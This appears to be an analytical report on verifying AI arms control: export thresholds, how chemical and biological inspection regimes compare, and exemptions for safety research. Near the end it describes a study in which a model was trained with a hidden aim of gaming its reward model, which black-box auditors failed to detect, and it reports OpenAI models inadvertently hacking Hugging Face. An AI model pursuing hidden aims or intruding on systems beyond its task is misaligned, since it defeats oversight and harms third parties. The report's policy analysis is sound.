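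### Checking the exemption for recommender systems

The remote-access rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products, posts or videos that an online shop or social media company shows each user. The bureau says these systems "do not pose the same national security threat". That is plausible, and the exemption spares a large civilian business. But recommenders can run on the same chips as language models, and one customer may have both. ByteDance, for example, owns TikTok and develops language models.

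The bureau requires data centres and exporters to investigate their customers, including who owns them. These checks can identify a customer as ByteDance, but they can't show what ByteDance is running at a given time. Contracts and written assurances would help, mainly by making it easier to punish a customer who lied.

An operator could also measure activity. Gargiulo and Kulp's power probe can distinguish training from inference, but companies train recommenders as well as run them. Older recommenders spend much of their time looking up users and products in enormous tables, which puts an unusual load on memory. Some newer ones use the transformer, the network design behind most language models, so memory load is becoming a less reliable way to identify recommenders.

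The flow of requests may be better evidence. Fewer people shop or watch videos at four in the morning than in the evening, so a real recommender should be less busy then, and its answers should go to the shop or app. If thousands of chips work at a constant rate and serve no users, they are probably training a model. That model could still be a recommender learning from yesterday's clicks, and ruling out a language model would require examining the code and training data, which cloud customers pay partly to keep private.

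Regulators could make the task easier by requiring exempt work to run on separate racks, with regular audits of the software. An auditor would then only have to recognise one kind of program instead of classifying everything in the building. Without an arrangement like this, the rule's numerical threshold is clear, but its exemption depends largely on the customer's word.

### China's draft list

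China has its own catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), published Announcement No. 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The public could comment until 15 November. Companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately and must keep doing so until the final version takes effect.

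The magazine writer 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out the main thresholds. The core technology of a large model would need a licence if any one of these is true:

- Training used at least 10^26 FLOP.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters, or weights.
- Its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

*谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, gives the same three figures. The business news site Caixin (财新网) also reports the 2-trillion limit in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026).

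According to 荣, three Chinese models exceed 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. Most of this makes little practical difference, because the draft excludes technology that is already public. DeepSeek had published its model's weights, so the exclusion applies to that model and to the open versions of Kimi and Qwen, but not to ERNIE 5.0, which is closed.

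A different group of entries covers agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. An agent's planning technology would need a licence if it can break a task into at least 20 steps, do so correctly at least 80% of the time and complete at least 90% of the steps. A second entry covers systems in which 60 or more agents work together, and a third covers agents that can use at least 200 outside tools. Unlike a chip's TPP, a success rate depends on the tasks chosen. A developer whose agent completes 95% of easy tasks could choose harder ones and report 85%, which is below the threshold, so the entries need an agreed test.

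This list uses purpose as a criterion too. 玉渊谭天 explains that China would normally require a licence to export sufficiently capable agent technology, but would ban the export if the technology is wholly or mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. China would also ban the export of models trained on what it classes as "core" national data and require a licence for those trained on "important" data, whatever their size.

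China's draft would also ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, according to an official question-and-answer page (商务部, 2026). It would only require a licence for technology that helps find vulnerabilities, the weaknesses in software that attackers exploit. This division is sensible if the technologies are separate products, because defenders constantly need to find vulnerabilities and have less need for programs that keep changing to avoid detection. But security companies also write hostile code to test their customers' defences, and a general model may be able to both find vulnerabilities and write malicious code. An exporter could describe such a model as a vulnerability finder, and officials would have to test what else it does.

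The ministry says the controls don't cover online access, apps or small versions that run on a customer's device, so foreigners could still use restricted models over the internet. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, but a Chinese company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. A company could also get an automatic licence to publish a model's weights, even though licensing the same model to one foreign firm might require a full review.

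That makes more sense if China wants the list to keep its companies and their technology under its control, as well as to stop dangerous models from spreading. 荣 links the draft to Manus, an agent company that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to a sale to Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026, Chinese authorities ordered the parties to undo the deal. Companies now have to register if they sell listed technology abroad, license it for foreign use or come under foreign control. 玉渊谭天 reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered soon after the announcement and then went ahead with open releases and foreign licensing.

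### What the thresholds can and cannot do

Lists are attractive because two people who distrust each other can often check an item and get the same answer. For instance, the model behind ChatBIT has 13 billion weights, far below China's size limit, whatever the Chinese military does with it. That is easy to verify, but it doesn't show how dangerous the model is. The AI thresholds vary a good deal in how easy they are to check, and each leaves a fairly obvious way to stay below it.

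| Threshold | What someone has to check | How to stay below it |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 TPP per chip (US) | The chip's data sheet, or a test of the chip | Design a slightly weaker chip and use more of them |
| 12 million TPP for certain customers (US) | How many chips each customer rents, and who owns the customer | Rent from several unconnected data centres |
| 10^26 FLOP (US until rescinded; Chinese draft) | Training records and chip-hours | Train more efficiently, or start from another model |
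| 2 trillion parameters (Chinese draft) | The weight file | Build a smaller model |
| Global top ten (Chinese draft) | An agreed ranking | Do badly on the tests, or wait for competitors to improve |

Efficiency gains weaken any fixed limit on computation. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight months. A model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need

10^26 × (1/2)^3 = 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP

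after two years, and would no longer need a licence. A government could lower the threshold to keep up, but it would then cover more and more ordinary companies. China's top-ten rule avoids this by moving with the field. The price is that a model can come off the list because ten better ones have appeared, although it is as dangerous as before.

Developers can also divide up the training. One company might use 6 × 10^25 FLOP and pass the model to another, which adds the same again. Neither reaches 10^26 FLOP alone, so a threshold has to apply to all of a model's training, including training by previous owners. Distillation is harder to count, because the smaller model may need little computation of its own but benefits from all the computation used to develop the stronger one.

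Because weights are easy to copy, requiring a licence for them is useful mainly before the first leak. A limit on chips remains partly effective even after some get past it, because a smuggler has to buy, hide and power each one.

Listing an item does more damage to civilian trade when more people use it. China's draft reduces the damage by allowing online access, but a foreign weapons designer can use that access too. The June order instead cut off access, including for harmless customers at home and abroad. This trade-off rarely arises with Schedule 1 chemicals such as sarin, because very few people need them.

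### Why an export list is not a treaty prohibition

An export control restricts what leaves a country or passes between foreigners, but usually doesn't restrict the country's own government. China's draft would stop a company from exporting technology that generates malicious code, but the Chinese military could still develop and use it. The US government can buy any number of the chips whose export it restricts. Each state mainly tries to keep others from gaining a capability, whereas the chemical weapons treaty bans its own members from having the weapons.

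A government can also change its export list without anyone else's agreement. The United States announced a worldwide control on weights, abandoned it after four months and formally repealed it eighteen months later. It also tightened and then relaxed its chip policy towards China. China's catalogue is no more stable, since the ministry promises to remove technologies as they become outdated. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by a Washington research centre, notes that the catalogue does not explain how officials review restricted exports, which other Chinese laws cover. A state that gave up part of its AI programme in return for a rival's restraint would want more certainty than these export lists provide.

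An export list also gives a rival country no right to inspect. American officials can penalise an exporter that lies about a data centre in Malaysia, but China cannot use the rule to check data centres in Texas. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules also restrict trade, but the treaty requires every member to declare its own plants and admit inspectors.

Negotiators could still reuse some of the technical work. Customs officials and chip companies already know how to calculate TPP, and the United States and China each chose 10^26 FLOP as a threshold for controlling models. A treaty could require a declaration for any model above that threshold, much as using a tonne of thiodiglycol requires one. The two governments would then have to report their own largest models to each other, including any built for their armed forces.

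## Whether AI is more like chemistry or biology

Declarations of large AI models would be of little use if nobody could check them. The chemical weapons treaty has inspectors and the biological weapons treaty does not. This fits Vaynman and Volpe's view that states can inspect chemistry but that modern biotechnology is in the dead zone. Negotiators have a working model to copy if AI resembles chemistry, but only a record of failed talks if it resembles biology.

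### What chemical inspectors do

Every member of the chemical treaty sends a yearly declaration to the OPCW, the inspectorate in The Hague. It covers sites that handle scheduled chemicals and sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year of unscheduled organic chemicals. The threshold is 30 tonnes for a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, because many nerve and blister agents contain these elements and a plant that handles them could be easier to convert to weapons production. About 5,000 industrial sites worldwide are open to routine inspection, and most of them make only unscheduled chemicals.

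The ink factory that uses 20 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year would get at least 48 hours' notice of an inspection, which can last up to 96 hours. Inspectors compare its purchases, stocks and sales with its declaration and check whether the equipment suits the product. Plants with Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals get at least 120 hours' notice, and their inspections last no more than a day. The OPCW does about 240 industry inspections in a normal year, so the average site would wait roughly 20 years for one. Inspectors visit the riskier Schedule 2 sites more often.

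Inspectors may also take samples. They carry a machine that separates a mixture and identifies its ingredients, and they can run its software in a "blinded" mode that reports only chemicals relevant to the treaty. The factory can therefore show that it has no mustard gas without revealing its ink recipe. This comes close to the ideal check that *The Manhattan Trap* describes.

A member that suspects another can demand a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. The host can't refuse, though three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop an abusive request within 12 hours. The host must bring the inspectors to the site's perimeter within 36 hours of their arrival in the country and let them inside within 108 hours. While they wait, the inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site. Members have preferred to settle their suspicions in other ways, so nobody knows how well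 a challenge inspection would work against a determined cheat.

Under managed access, hosts may protect unrelated secrets by removing papers, covering equipment, logging off computers, or letting inspectors pick a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. In return, they must try to answer the inspectors' concerns by other means. Inspectors can still check a chemical plant under these limits because much of the evidence is in its tanks and pipes. In a data centre, however, logging off the computers would hide most of what the inspectors came to see.

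### Why biology has no inspectors

The biological treaty left its members to police one another. In 1991, some wanted to negotiate stronger checks, but the United States blocked this because it thought no international body could verify compliance. It accepted only a technical study, VEREX, in which experts assessed 21 possible measures. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, calls the results vague and inconclusive.

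Several governments held trial inspections in the 1990s. Canada and the Netherlands rehearsed one at a large vaccine plant, and Britain held practice inspections at its own sites. The results were fairly encouraging about interviews, records and the protection of commercial secrets. But the hosts cooperated and had nothing to hide. Such trials can show how often inspectors raise false alarms and how much they learn about a company's business, but they provide very little evidence about how often inspectors miss violations.

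The Clinton administration shared the earlier doubts about verification but thought that greater openness could still deter cheating. Formal talks on an inspection protocol began in 1995. By 2001 the chairman had produced a compromise text with declarations, visits to some declared sites and investigations of suspected violations.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the proposed biological weapons protocol. His statement appears in *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001), published by the State Department's International Information Programs. Mahley explained that inspection works for chemistry because the ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment, so finding an undeclared plant is suspicious in itself. But almost any sizeable biological laboratory could do weapons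 work, he said, and the United States had thousands or tens of thousands of relevant sites, which kept changing.

States could therefore declare only some of the relevant sites, and inspectors could visit only some of those. If a hypothetical country had 10,000 relevant laboratories, declared 500 and received 10 visits a year, a weapons laboratory placed at random among the 10,000 would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being visited each year. If the government left that laboratory off the declaration, the chance would be zero.

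Mahley also feared that inspections would expose American secrets. The United States had the largest declared biodefence programme and so the most to lose. A drug company's total capacity could reveal how large a market it expected, and the arrangement of its equipment could show a competitor how it kept costs down. If the company concealed these details, rivals could claim it was hiding a weapon. American officials had also concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not give useful, accurate or complete information.

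Most of the other negotiators disagreed. *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims) reports that more than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks had just supported using the chairman's text as the basis for a final decision. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group, argued that the protocol's confidentiality rules would protect the United States from undue burden and that the protocol would make illicit programmes harder and less attractive. James Leonard, a former American ambassador, conceded to Congress that the text was imperfect but thought it would still improve American security (International Information Programs, 2001).

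Mahley's argument about numbers is strong against random visits but weaker against investigations of particular suspects, which don't require a complete list of laboratories. The remaining disagreement was about how much good an inspection system does if it will probably miss a careful violator, and the same disagreement would arise over AI.

Ward thinks the talks would have failed even without the American decision. Developing countries wanted aid for laboratories and an end to export controls. They also proposed letting technical assistance visits replace random inspections, which could have left a year with no random inspections. Russia wanted threshold quantities of microbes and toxins, below which inspectors would presume a laboratory innocent. Ward calls these "safe harbors" for weapons work, since the treaty forbids any quantity that lacks a peaceful justification. Russia also tried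 to exclude evidence from defectors.

An AI treaty could create similar safe harbours. A limit of 10^26 FLOP is a reasonable trigger for declarations, but if all smaller training runs are presumed legitimate, a weapons programme can keep its runs below the limit. Negotiators should also expect resistance to whistleblower evidence, one of the checks that Baker and colleagues propose.

### Where the Geneva talks stand

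Members of the Biological Weapons Convention put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they set up a working group that decides by consensus. The group was supposed to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. CBW Events (2025) reported that delegates had reached only page 21 of a 29-page draft when time ran out at that December's session.

Talks in the BWC Working Group had got much further by August 2026. States had formally or informally agreed on 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), and the part on verification was nearly settled. But any state can still reopen its earlier concessions if the report as a whole fails. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) identifies Iran and Russia as the main objectors in recent sessions and notes that the United States questioned wording about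 "legally-binding" measures. The final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the whole process could implode.

Under the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), members would set up a further group to develop measures such as compulsory declarations, on-site checks and investigations, but agreement would not create an inspectorate. Members would also hold voluntary trials with industry. The new group would report to the following review conference, due in 2032, or to an earlier special conference if members asked for one. In August, delegates agreed that the new group should discuss prohibited activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations.

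In September 2025 President Trump promised an "AI verification system that everyone can trust" for the Biological Weapons Convention (Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*). AI might help members compare the information they already share. But Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that software can't create inspection rights that states have not agreed to.

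### Seven attributes compared

| Attribute | Chemistry | Biology | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militarily significant quantity | Usually tonnes | Grams to start a culture, kilograms for a large attack | Thousands of chips to train a leading model; one file and a few servers to use it |
| Physical signature | Corrosion-resistant equipment, waste treatment, chemical traces | Fermenters and filters that vaccine makers also use | Power, cooling and fast connections at a large cluster; almost none for a file |
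| Number of sites | About 5,000 industrial sites open to routine inspection | Thousands or tens of thousands in the United States alone | Few enough to list for the largest clusters; far too many for small ones |
| Regrowth or copying | None: each batch needs new ingredients | Days, from a small sample | Minutes or hours for weights; nobody can copy a chip like a file |
| Time to clean up evidence | Weeks or longer, and traces can last for years | Hours or days | Minutes to delete a file; months to move a large cluster |
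| Share of private industry | Most declared plants | Large, alongside universities, hospitals and state laboratories | Nearly all leading models |
| Commercial secrecy | Moderate: recipes, processes and customers | High: strains, capacity and plant layout | Very high: weights, data, methods and users' questions |

The number of sites, the ability to regrow a stock and the speed of cleaning up explain why chemistry has inspectors and biology doesn't better than ownership does, since private companies dominate both fields. In 1992, investigators collected soil from a Kurdish village that Iraqi aircraft had bombed in 1988, and a British laboratory still found breakdown products of sarin in it. A biologist, by contrast, can sterilise a fermenter with steam in about an hour. Fragments of DNA may survive, but they might match a microbe that the laboratory had a good reason to keep.

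In most rows of the table, AI has two very different answers, because large computing clusters resemble chemistry while model weights resemble biology or are worse.

### Large clusters as chemical plants

Mahley's account of why chemical inspection works applies quite well to large clusters. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a data centre with 20,000 AI chips draws 28 megawatts, about as much as 23,000 American homes. It needs a substantial grid connection and a building that satellites can see. If a state promised to declare every such site but left one out, its treaty partners could demand an explanation before they knew what the chips were doing.

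The resemblance ends once a training run is over. Chemical work contaminates pipes and seals, but a chip that trained a prohibited model last month looks the same as one that forecast the weather. The operator may have logs, and can delete or forge them. Suppose an inspector visits a cluster for one randomly chosen day in a year when it hosts a 30-day prohibited run. The chance of arriving during the run is

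30 ÷ 365 ≈ 8%.

At the OPCW's average rate of one visit every 20 years, the chance in any given year falls to about 0.4%.

Occasional visits are therefore a poor model for AI, even at sites that resemble chemical plants. Nuclear inspection is closer, because inspectors leave cameras and seals behind to cover the time between visits. Nuclear inspectors can also take measurements that identify a specific banned item. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives the example of the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. But inspectors can't use a power meter on a cluster to distinguish a prohibited model from a permitted one of the same size.

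### Weights as microbes

A vial of anthrax and a file of model weights are both small, easy to hide and easy to reproduce, so destroying one sample or copy does not show that no others remain. Inspectors trying to confirm that a state had given up a prohibited model would face the same difficulty as inspectors looking for a hidden bacterial culture, and the file could also leave the country over the internet.

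Many dangerous microbes occur in nature, but a leading AI model has to be trained, usually in a large cluster, so the only copies are initially in a few known places. Smallpox is a better comparison than anthrax, which is found in soil, because the smallpox virus no longer circulates and only two laboratories officially hold it. Guarding the original copies makes sense for both smallpox and AI models, but it no longer works once a developer publishes a model's weights.

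A stolen model also still needs chips. At two bytes per weight, a model with 2 trillion weights takes up 4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. To run it at full precision, the thief has to hold all those weights in memory. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so this takes

4,000 ÷ 141 ≈ 28.4,

or at least 29 chips, and in practice four servers with eight chips each. The thief could compress the weights and manage with fewer. Four servers fit in an office, and no inspectorate could find every office that has them. Running ten thousand copies at once, for example to attack many networks, would take hundreds of thousands of chips on the same assumptions, though one loaded copy can answer many users. Theft therefore removes the large cluster from the work of making a model, but not always from using it on a large scale.

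Microbes are more dangerous than model weights in that a contagious one can spread without any equipment. Weights are more dangerous in that they can be copied exactly, whereas a culture can weaken or die in storage, and a new owner can fine-tune them for a new task in days.

### Skill and small training runs

Biological weapons programmes depend heavily on people who know how to grow, dry and disperse microbes. An inspector can't count that knowledge or take it away, and it remains after the equipment is gone. AI research is similar. A training method may be a few pages of code, and engineers who change employers take their practical experience with them.

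More efficient training methods also weaken the comparison between clusters and chemical plants. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 10,000 chips about 29 days. If researchers could get the same result with a tenth of the computation, 1,000 chips could do it in that time, and with a hundredth, 100 chips could. The hardware would then fit in a room in an ordinary office instead of requiring an industrial site with a large power supply. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* repeats an earlier observation that AI advances in small laboratories and computing clusters, whereas nuclear weapons need heavy infrastructure.

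That observation understates how much computation the leading models still use. But better methods can greatly reduce the computation needed for a given AI capability, and chemistry has nothing quite like this. Chemists can improve the yield of a reaction, but that doesn't change the amount of nerve agent they have to make for an army that needs ten tonnes.

### What the chemical treaty's advisers found

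A 15-member working group of the OPCW spent 2025 studying AI and reported in March 2026. Most of its verification recommendations concern AI as a tool for inspectors. It wants software that turns old and new declarations, in several languages, into searchable records, with an expert approving each one. Other programs could look for inconsistencies, such as a supplier that reports selling far more thiodiglycol than its customers report buying. The group also recommends testing AI that interprets chemical measurements or combines data from several sensors, including those on drones.

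Its proposed signs of misuse are closer to what an AI treaty would need. They include unusual patterns of questions on chemical design services, anonymous connections used for sensitive questions, rapid testing of new weapon ingredients, and purchases of toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason. The company that runs a service can see its customers' questions, but OPCW inspectors normally can't. If someone runs a downloaded tool on a private computer, nobody else can see the questions.

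The OPCW group was also concerned about cloud laboratories, where customers send instructions over the internet and robots do the experiments. The group cites a RAND paper that identified 15 organisations offering such services. The customer and the chemicals may be in different countries, just as the four tenants' engineers may work far from the shared data centre. An inspector at the laboratory would find ordinary equipment and a list of jobs. In "self-driving" laboratories, software also chooses the next experiment.

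These laboratories make chemistry a little more like AI. There are only a few of them for now, so governments could require each one to check its customers. The group thinks the laboratories' digital records might also help oversight, depending on how operators design them.

The group accepts that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. It suggests sharing the warning signs with national authorities, keeping a list of companies that sell chemical design tools, and paying particular attention to tools that don't require users to prove who they are. So the inspectorate with the most relevant experience can inspect a chemical plant that uses AI but can't demand to examine the model.

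### Which comparison to use

The comparison with chemistry best fits an agreement about large training runs. States could declare their large clusters, treat any undeclared one as suspicious, and use instruments that reveal only what the treaty requires, as blinded sampling does. There is also evidence from the chemical industry that private companies will tolerate inspectors when the rules protect their recipes. The argument holds only if large clusters remain necessary for whatever the treaty is meant to stop.

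For a ban on fine-tuning a model for weapons work, biology is the more realistic comparison. An outsider would have to search a huge number of ordinary sites for work that leaves almost no trace, and each search would risk exposing valuable secrets. Mahley's objection then applies almost unchanged: a more intrusive system could do more damage to innocent companies and still miss the violator. The comparison's weak point is that it attributes the failure of the 2001 negotiations to the technology. Most of the negotiating states wanted to go ahead, and some of the others had political reasons to obstruct.

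There is also a good case that neither comparison helps much. AI has no equivalent of sarin for inspectors to look for, and it allows checks that neither chemistry nor biology does. If a state kept its data and code, an inspector could in principle rerun a sample of declared training on a secured computer and see whether it produced nearly the same weights, whereas a past fermentation cannot be rerun. Mahley blamed the protocol's problems on copying the chemical system and called for a new approach, though the United States had none ready.

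Borrowing particular methods is more useful than borrowing a whole treaty. Blinded analysis and the duty to declare large plants would work for computing clusters, with permanent instruments replacing occasional visits. For model weights, the better precedent is smallpox laboratory security, with few copies, controlled access and a record of everyone who enters. Negotiators would also have to work faster than their predecessors. Negotiations on the failed protocol took six and a half years, and the current talks may lead only to a proposal in 2032. By then, the chips and training methods described in an AI treaty would probably be several generations old.

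## Exemptions for safety, defensive and evaluation research

Defending against a danger often requires a sample of it. The two laboratories that officially hold the smallpox virus, one in Russia and one in the United States, keep it partly so that scientists can test vaccines and drugs. Designers of gas masks need nerve agent, and people who write antivirus software need computer viruses. A treaty that bans the sample outright stops this work, but an exemption for defensive work permits some of the acts that the negotiators wanted to prevent.

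Suppose an AI treaty forbids fine-tuning a model to help people make pathogens. A safety institute wants to know how easily a thief could do this to a stolen model, so it does the fine-tuning itself. It ends up with the same file the thief would have. The institute has different reasons, better security and other plans for the file, but inspectors can't see any of these in the training run. Inspectors normally don't have to judge purpose when a rule covers activities, but a defensive exemption requires them to.

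### Three secret biodefence projects

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans members from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining dangerous agents except for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", where prophylactic means preventing disease. Research is not among the banned activities, and the treaty does not say where research ends and development begins. Article I also bans weapons and delivery equipment, with no exception for protective work.

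On 4 September 2001, six weeks after the United States rejected the inspection protocol, the New York Times disclosed three secret American projects that came close to these limits.

- In Clear Vision, the Central Intelligence Agency had a contractor build and test copies of a Soviet bomblet, a small bomb for scattering germs. It came from a weapons programme that the Soviet Union had partly hidden inside a civilian drug organisation.
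- In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency bought ordinary commercial equipment and built a small germ factory in Nevada, to learn whether terrorists could do so unnoticed. The factory made a harmless relative of anthrax.
- In Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a genetically modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described. According to *Project Jefferson*, an encyclopedia entry, the aim was to find out whether the strain resisted the American vaccine, and Pentagon lawyers reviewed the work.

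The government argued that all three projects were protective. Planners need to know how a bomblet spreads germs to prepare for an attack with one. Bacchus never made a dangerous microbe. A small culture of the modified anthrax would arguably pass the treaty's test of types and quantities, because researchers need the strain to test a vaccine against it.

Clear Vision was the hardest to justify. Critics argued that the ban on weapons has no exception for protective work, so a germ bomb is illegal whatever its builders hope to learn. Defenders replied that the ban covers only equipment "designed" for hostile use, and that the copies lacked a fuse and existed only for tests. The wording allows that reading, but the same reading would let a state develop most of a germ bomb by calling it a test article.

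Secrecy further weakened the American position. Treaty members exchange yearly declarations about their biodefence work to build confidence, and *Project Clear Vision*, another encyclopedia entry, notes that the United States left the project out of its declarations. When foreign governments learned of the copied bomb, they could rely only on the US government's account of its purpose. Paxton and Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington group, observe that the treaty's lack of monitoring makes it very difficult to know whether such activities are legitimate.

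Much biodefence raises no such doubts. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* describes work on detectors, filters and training for emergency crews as clearly benign. The paper is more doubtful about "threat assessment", which covered all three projects, and describes a wide grey area between permitted and prohibited work. Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025), in *The INTENT Framework*, still defend a definition based on intent but would add a tiered assessment of risk. Tiers would help here because they could require a state to give its partners more explanation for a copied bomb than for a better filter.

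### Small quantities at declared sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention also permits protective work, but it limits how much of a Schedule 1 agent, such as sarin, each site may make. A country may have one main small-scale facility. Its reaction vessels may hold no more than 100 litres each, and those above 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. One other site may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine need not declare it, but this exemption does not cover protective work.

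A state must notify the OPCW at least 180 days before a new declared facility of this kind starts operating. Inspectors can then compare the equipment with the description and check the records of what the site made, used and kept.

These limits make the owner's honesty less important. Ten kilograms of nerve agent is plenty for testing masks but far too little for a war, so even a laboratory that lied about its purpose could not supply an army. The limits do much less to prevent murder, because a few grams can be enough.

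Weights are easy to copy, so a cap for AI research has to limit something other than their quantity, such as the computation used, the number of people with access, or where the weights may go.

### How AI safety research produces dangerous samples

Developers and government institutes test whether models can help with weapons or cyberattacks, for instance by asking a model to break into a practice network and measuring how far it gets. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities at first. Wallace and colleagues went beyond testing by training gpt-oss as an attacker would.

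An outsider who could measure only a test's power use would see ordinary inference or a short training run, while someone who could read the logs would see requests for exploits or laboratory procedures. The best sign of a genuine test is that the testers give several models a fixed set of tasks with known answers, use no real targets, and buy no materials afterwards.

Attacks on real targets are much harder to explain. In July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. A victim's records of such an event show an intrusion but may not contain any proof that it was an accident.

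Researchers also train models to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere gave a model a hidden aim of getting high scores from the software that rates answers during training, even when this made its answers worse for users. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the weights and training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth could only ask the model questions, and failed to find it.

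A treaty inspector would often be in the fourth team's position. Even an inspector who found the hidden aim could not tell from the model alone whether its makers wanted to study deception or to give a rival a sabotaged product. The experiment's records would be better evidence, especially if they showed that the makers had planned to reveal the aim to the teams.

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, raises a different problem because it can make models more useful. In 2022 OpenAI used people's rankings of model answers to train models to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of an earlier model with 175 billion. In December 2024 the company described a method for training models to reason about its safety rules before they answer. Models trained this way resisted more attempts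 to trick them and refused fewer harmless requests.

A company could truthfully describe a training run as safety work even though an outsider would correctly see it as training a better general model. An exemption for alignment research would therefore cover some of the most commercially valuable training that AI companies do, unless it limited how much more capable a model could become.

### The codes that protect the internet

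Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it, has long depended on experts trying to break each other's published methods. Confidence in a method grows as these attempts fail. AI models are now used in this work too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented two results. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method meant to withstand quantum computers. The other improved an attack on a version of the cipher AES that has fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher.

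Neither result affected a system in use, and Anthropic published both. Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought this was an ideal time for AI to become good at such attacks, because engineers were still replacing older methods with new ones.

Later findings did affect systems in use. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that American agencies had warned the public about the discoveries three days earlier, but had said the weaknesses posed no immediate and widespread threat.

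Weeks earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and also helps protect American government networks, had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop this cryptography research. Any further work would go to a small team that coordinated closely with the NSA, according to a New York Times story summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

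The companies had restricted access to the findings and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Their joint statement did not announce a pause.

According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), it was still unclear the next day whether the work had stopped. Two unnamed sources then told Reuters that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused the work. That story, published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), dates Google's halt to November and Anthropic's to October. It adds that the NSA was considering whether to require security clearances and wanted to see any significant finding first.

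A Chinese official could reasonably suspect a weapons programme, because a small team with security clearances would be using some of the world's strongest models to find weaknesses in codes that protect the internet, and the NSA, a code-breaking agency, would learn of them first. The same arrangement would also suit a government that wanted to repair the weaknesses before criminals found them. The NSA's involvement wouldn't show which purpose it served, because the agency also helps defend American systems and could use a weakness against foreign systems while American ones were being repaired.

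Anthropic had good reason to publish in July and withhold in December, because publishing a flaw in a system that people still rely on helps attackers. But researchers learn how serious a flaw is only after they find it, so a treaty cannot use this distinction to decide which searches to permit.

A treaty could instead permit attacks on certain targets. AES with fewer rounds serves much the same purpose as the harmless microbe in Bacchus, since researchers can learn from attacking it without exposing anyone's messages. But a good attack on the simpler version may show how to attack the full one.

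### The research rules in MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains the fullest attempt to write research restrictions into an AI treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California. The draft caps training runs, but MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability has been falling by two-thirds each year. MIRI therefore also wants to stop the research behind this decline.

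Article VIII of the draft restricts four kinds of work:

- Training methods that would make general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to develop.
- Ways to train such systems outside monitored sites or to evade the limits on computation.
- Advances in manufacturing AI chips.
- Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international body would sort this research into two classes. States would have to monitor "controlled" research and make it available for review. They would have to prevent "prohibited" research entirely, and could not fund, teach or publish it.

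The draft allows research on specific applications, including drug discovery and climate modelling, as long as it does not advance general abilities. The draft has no separate exemption for alignment research or for tests of dangerous capabilities.

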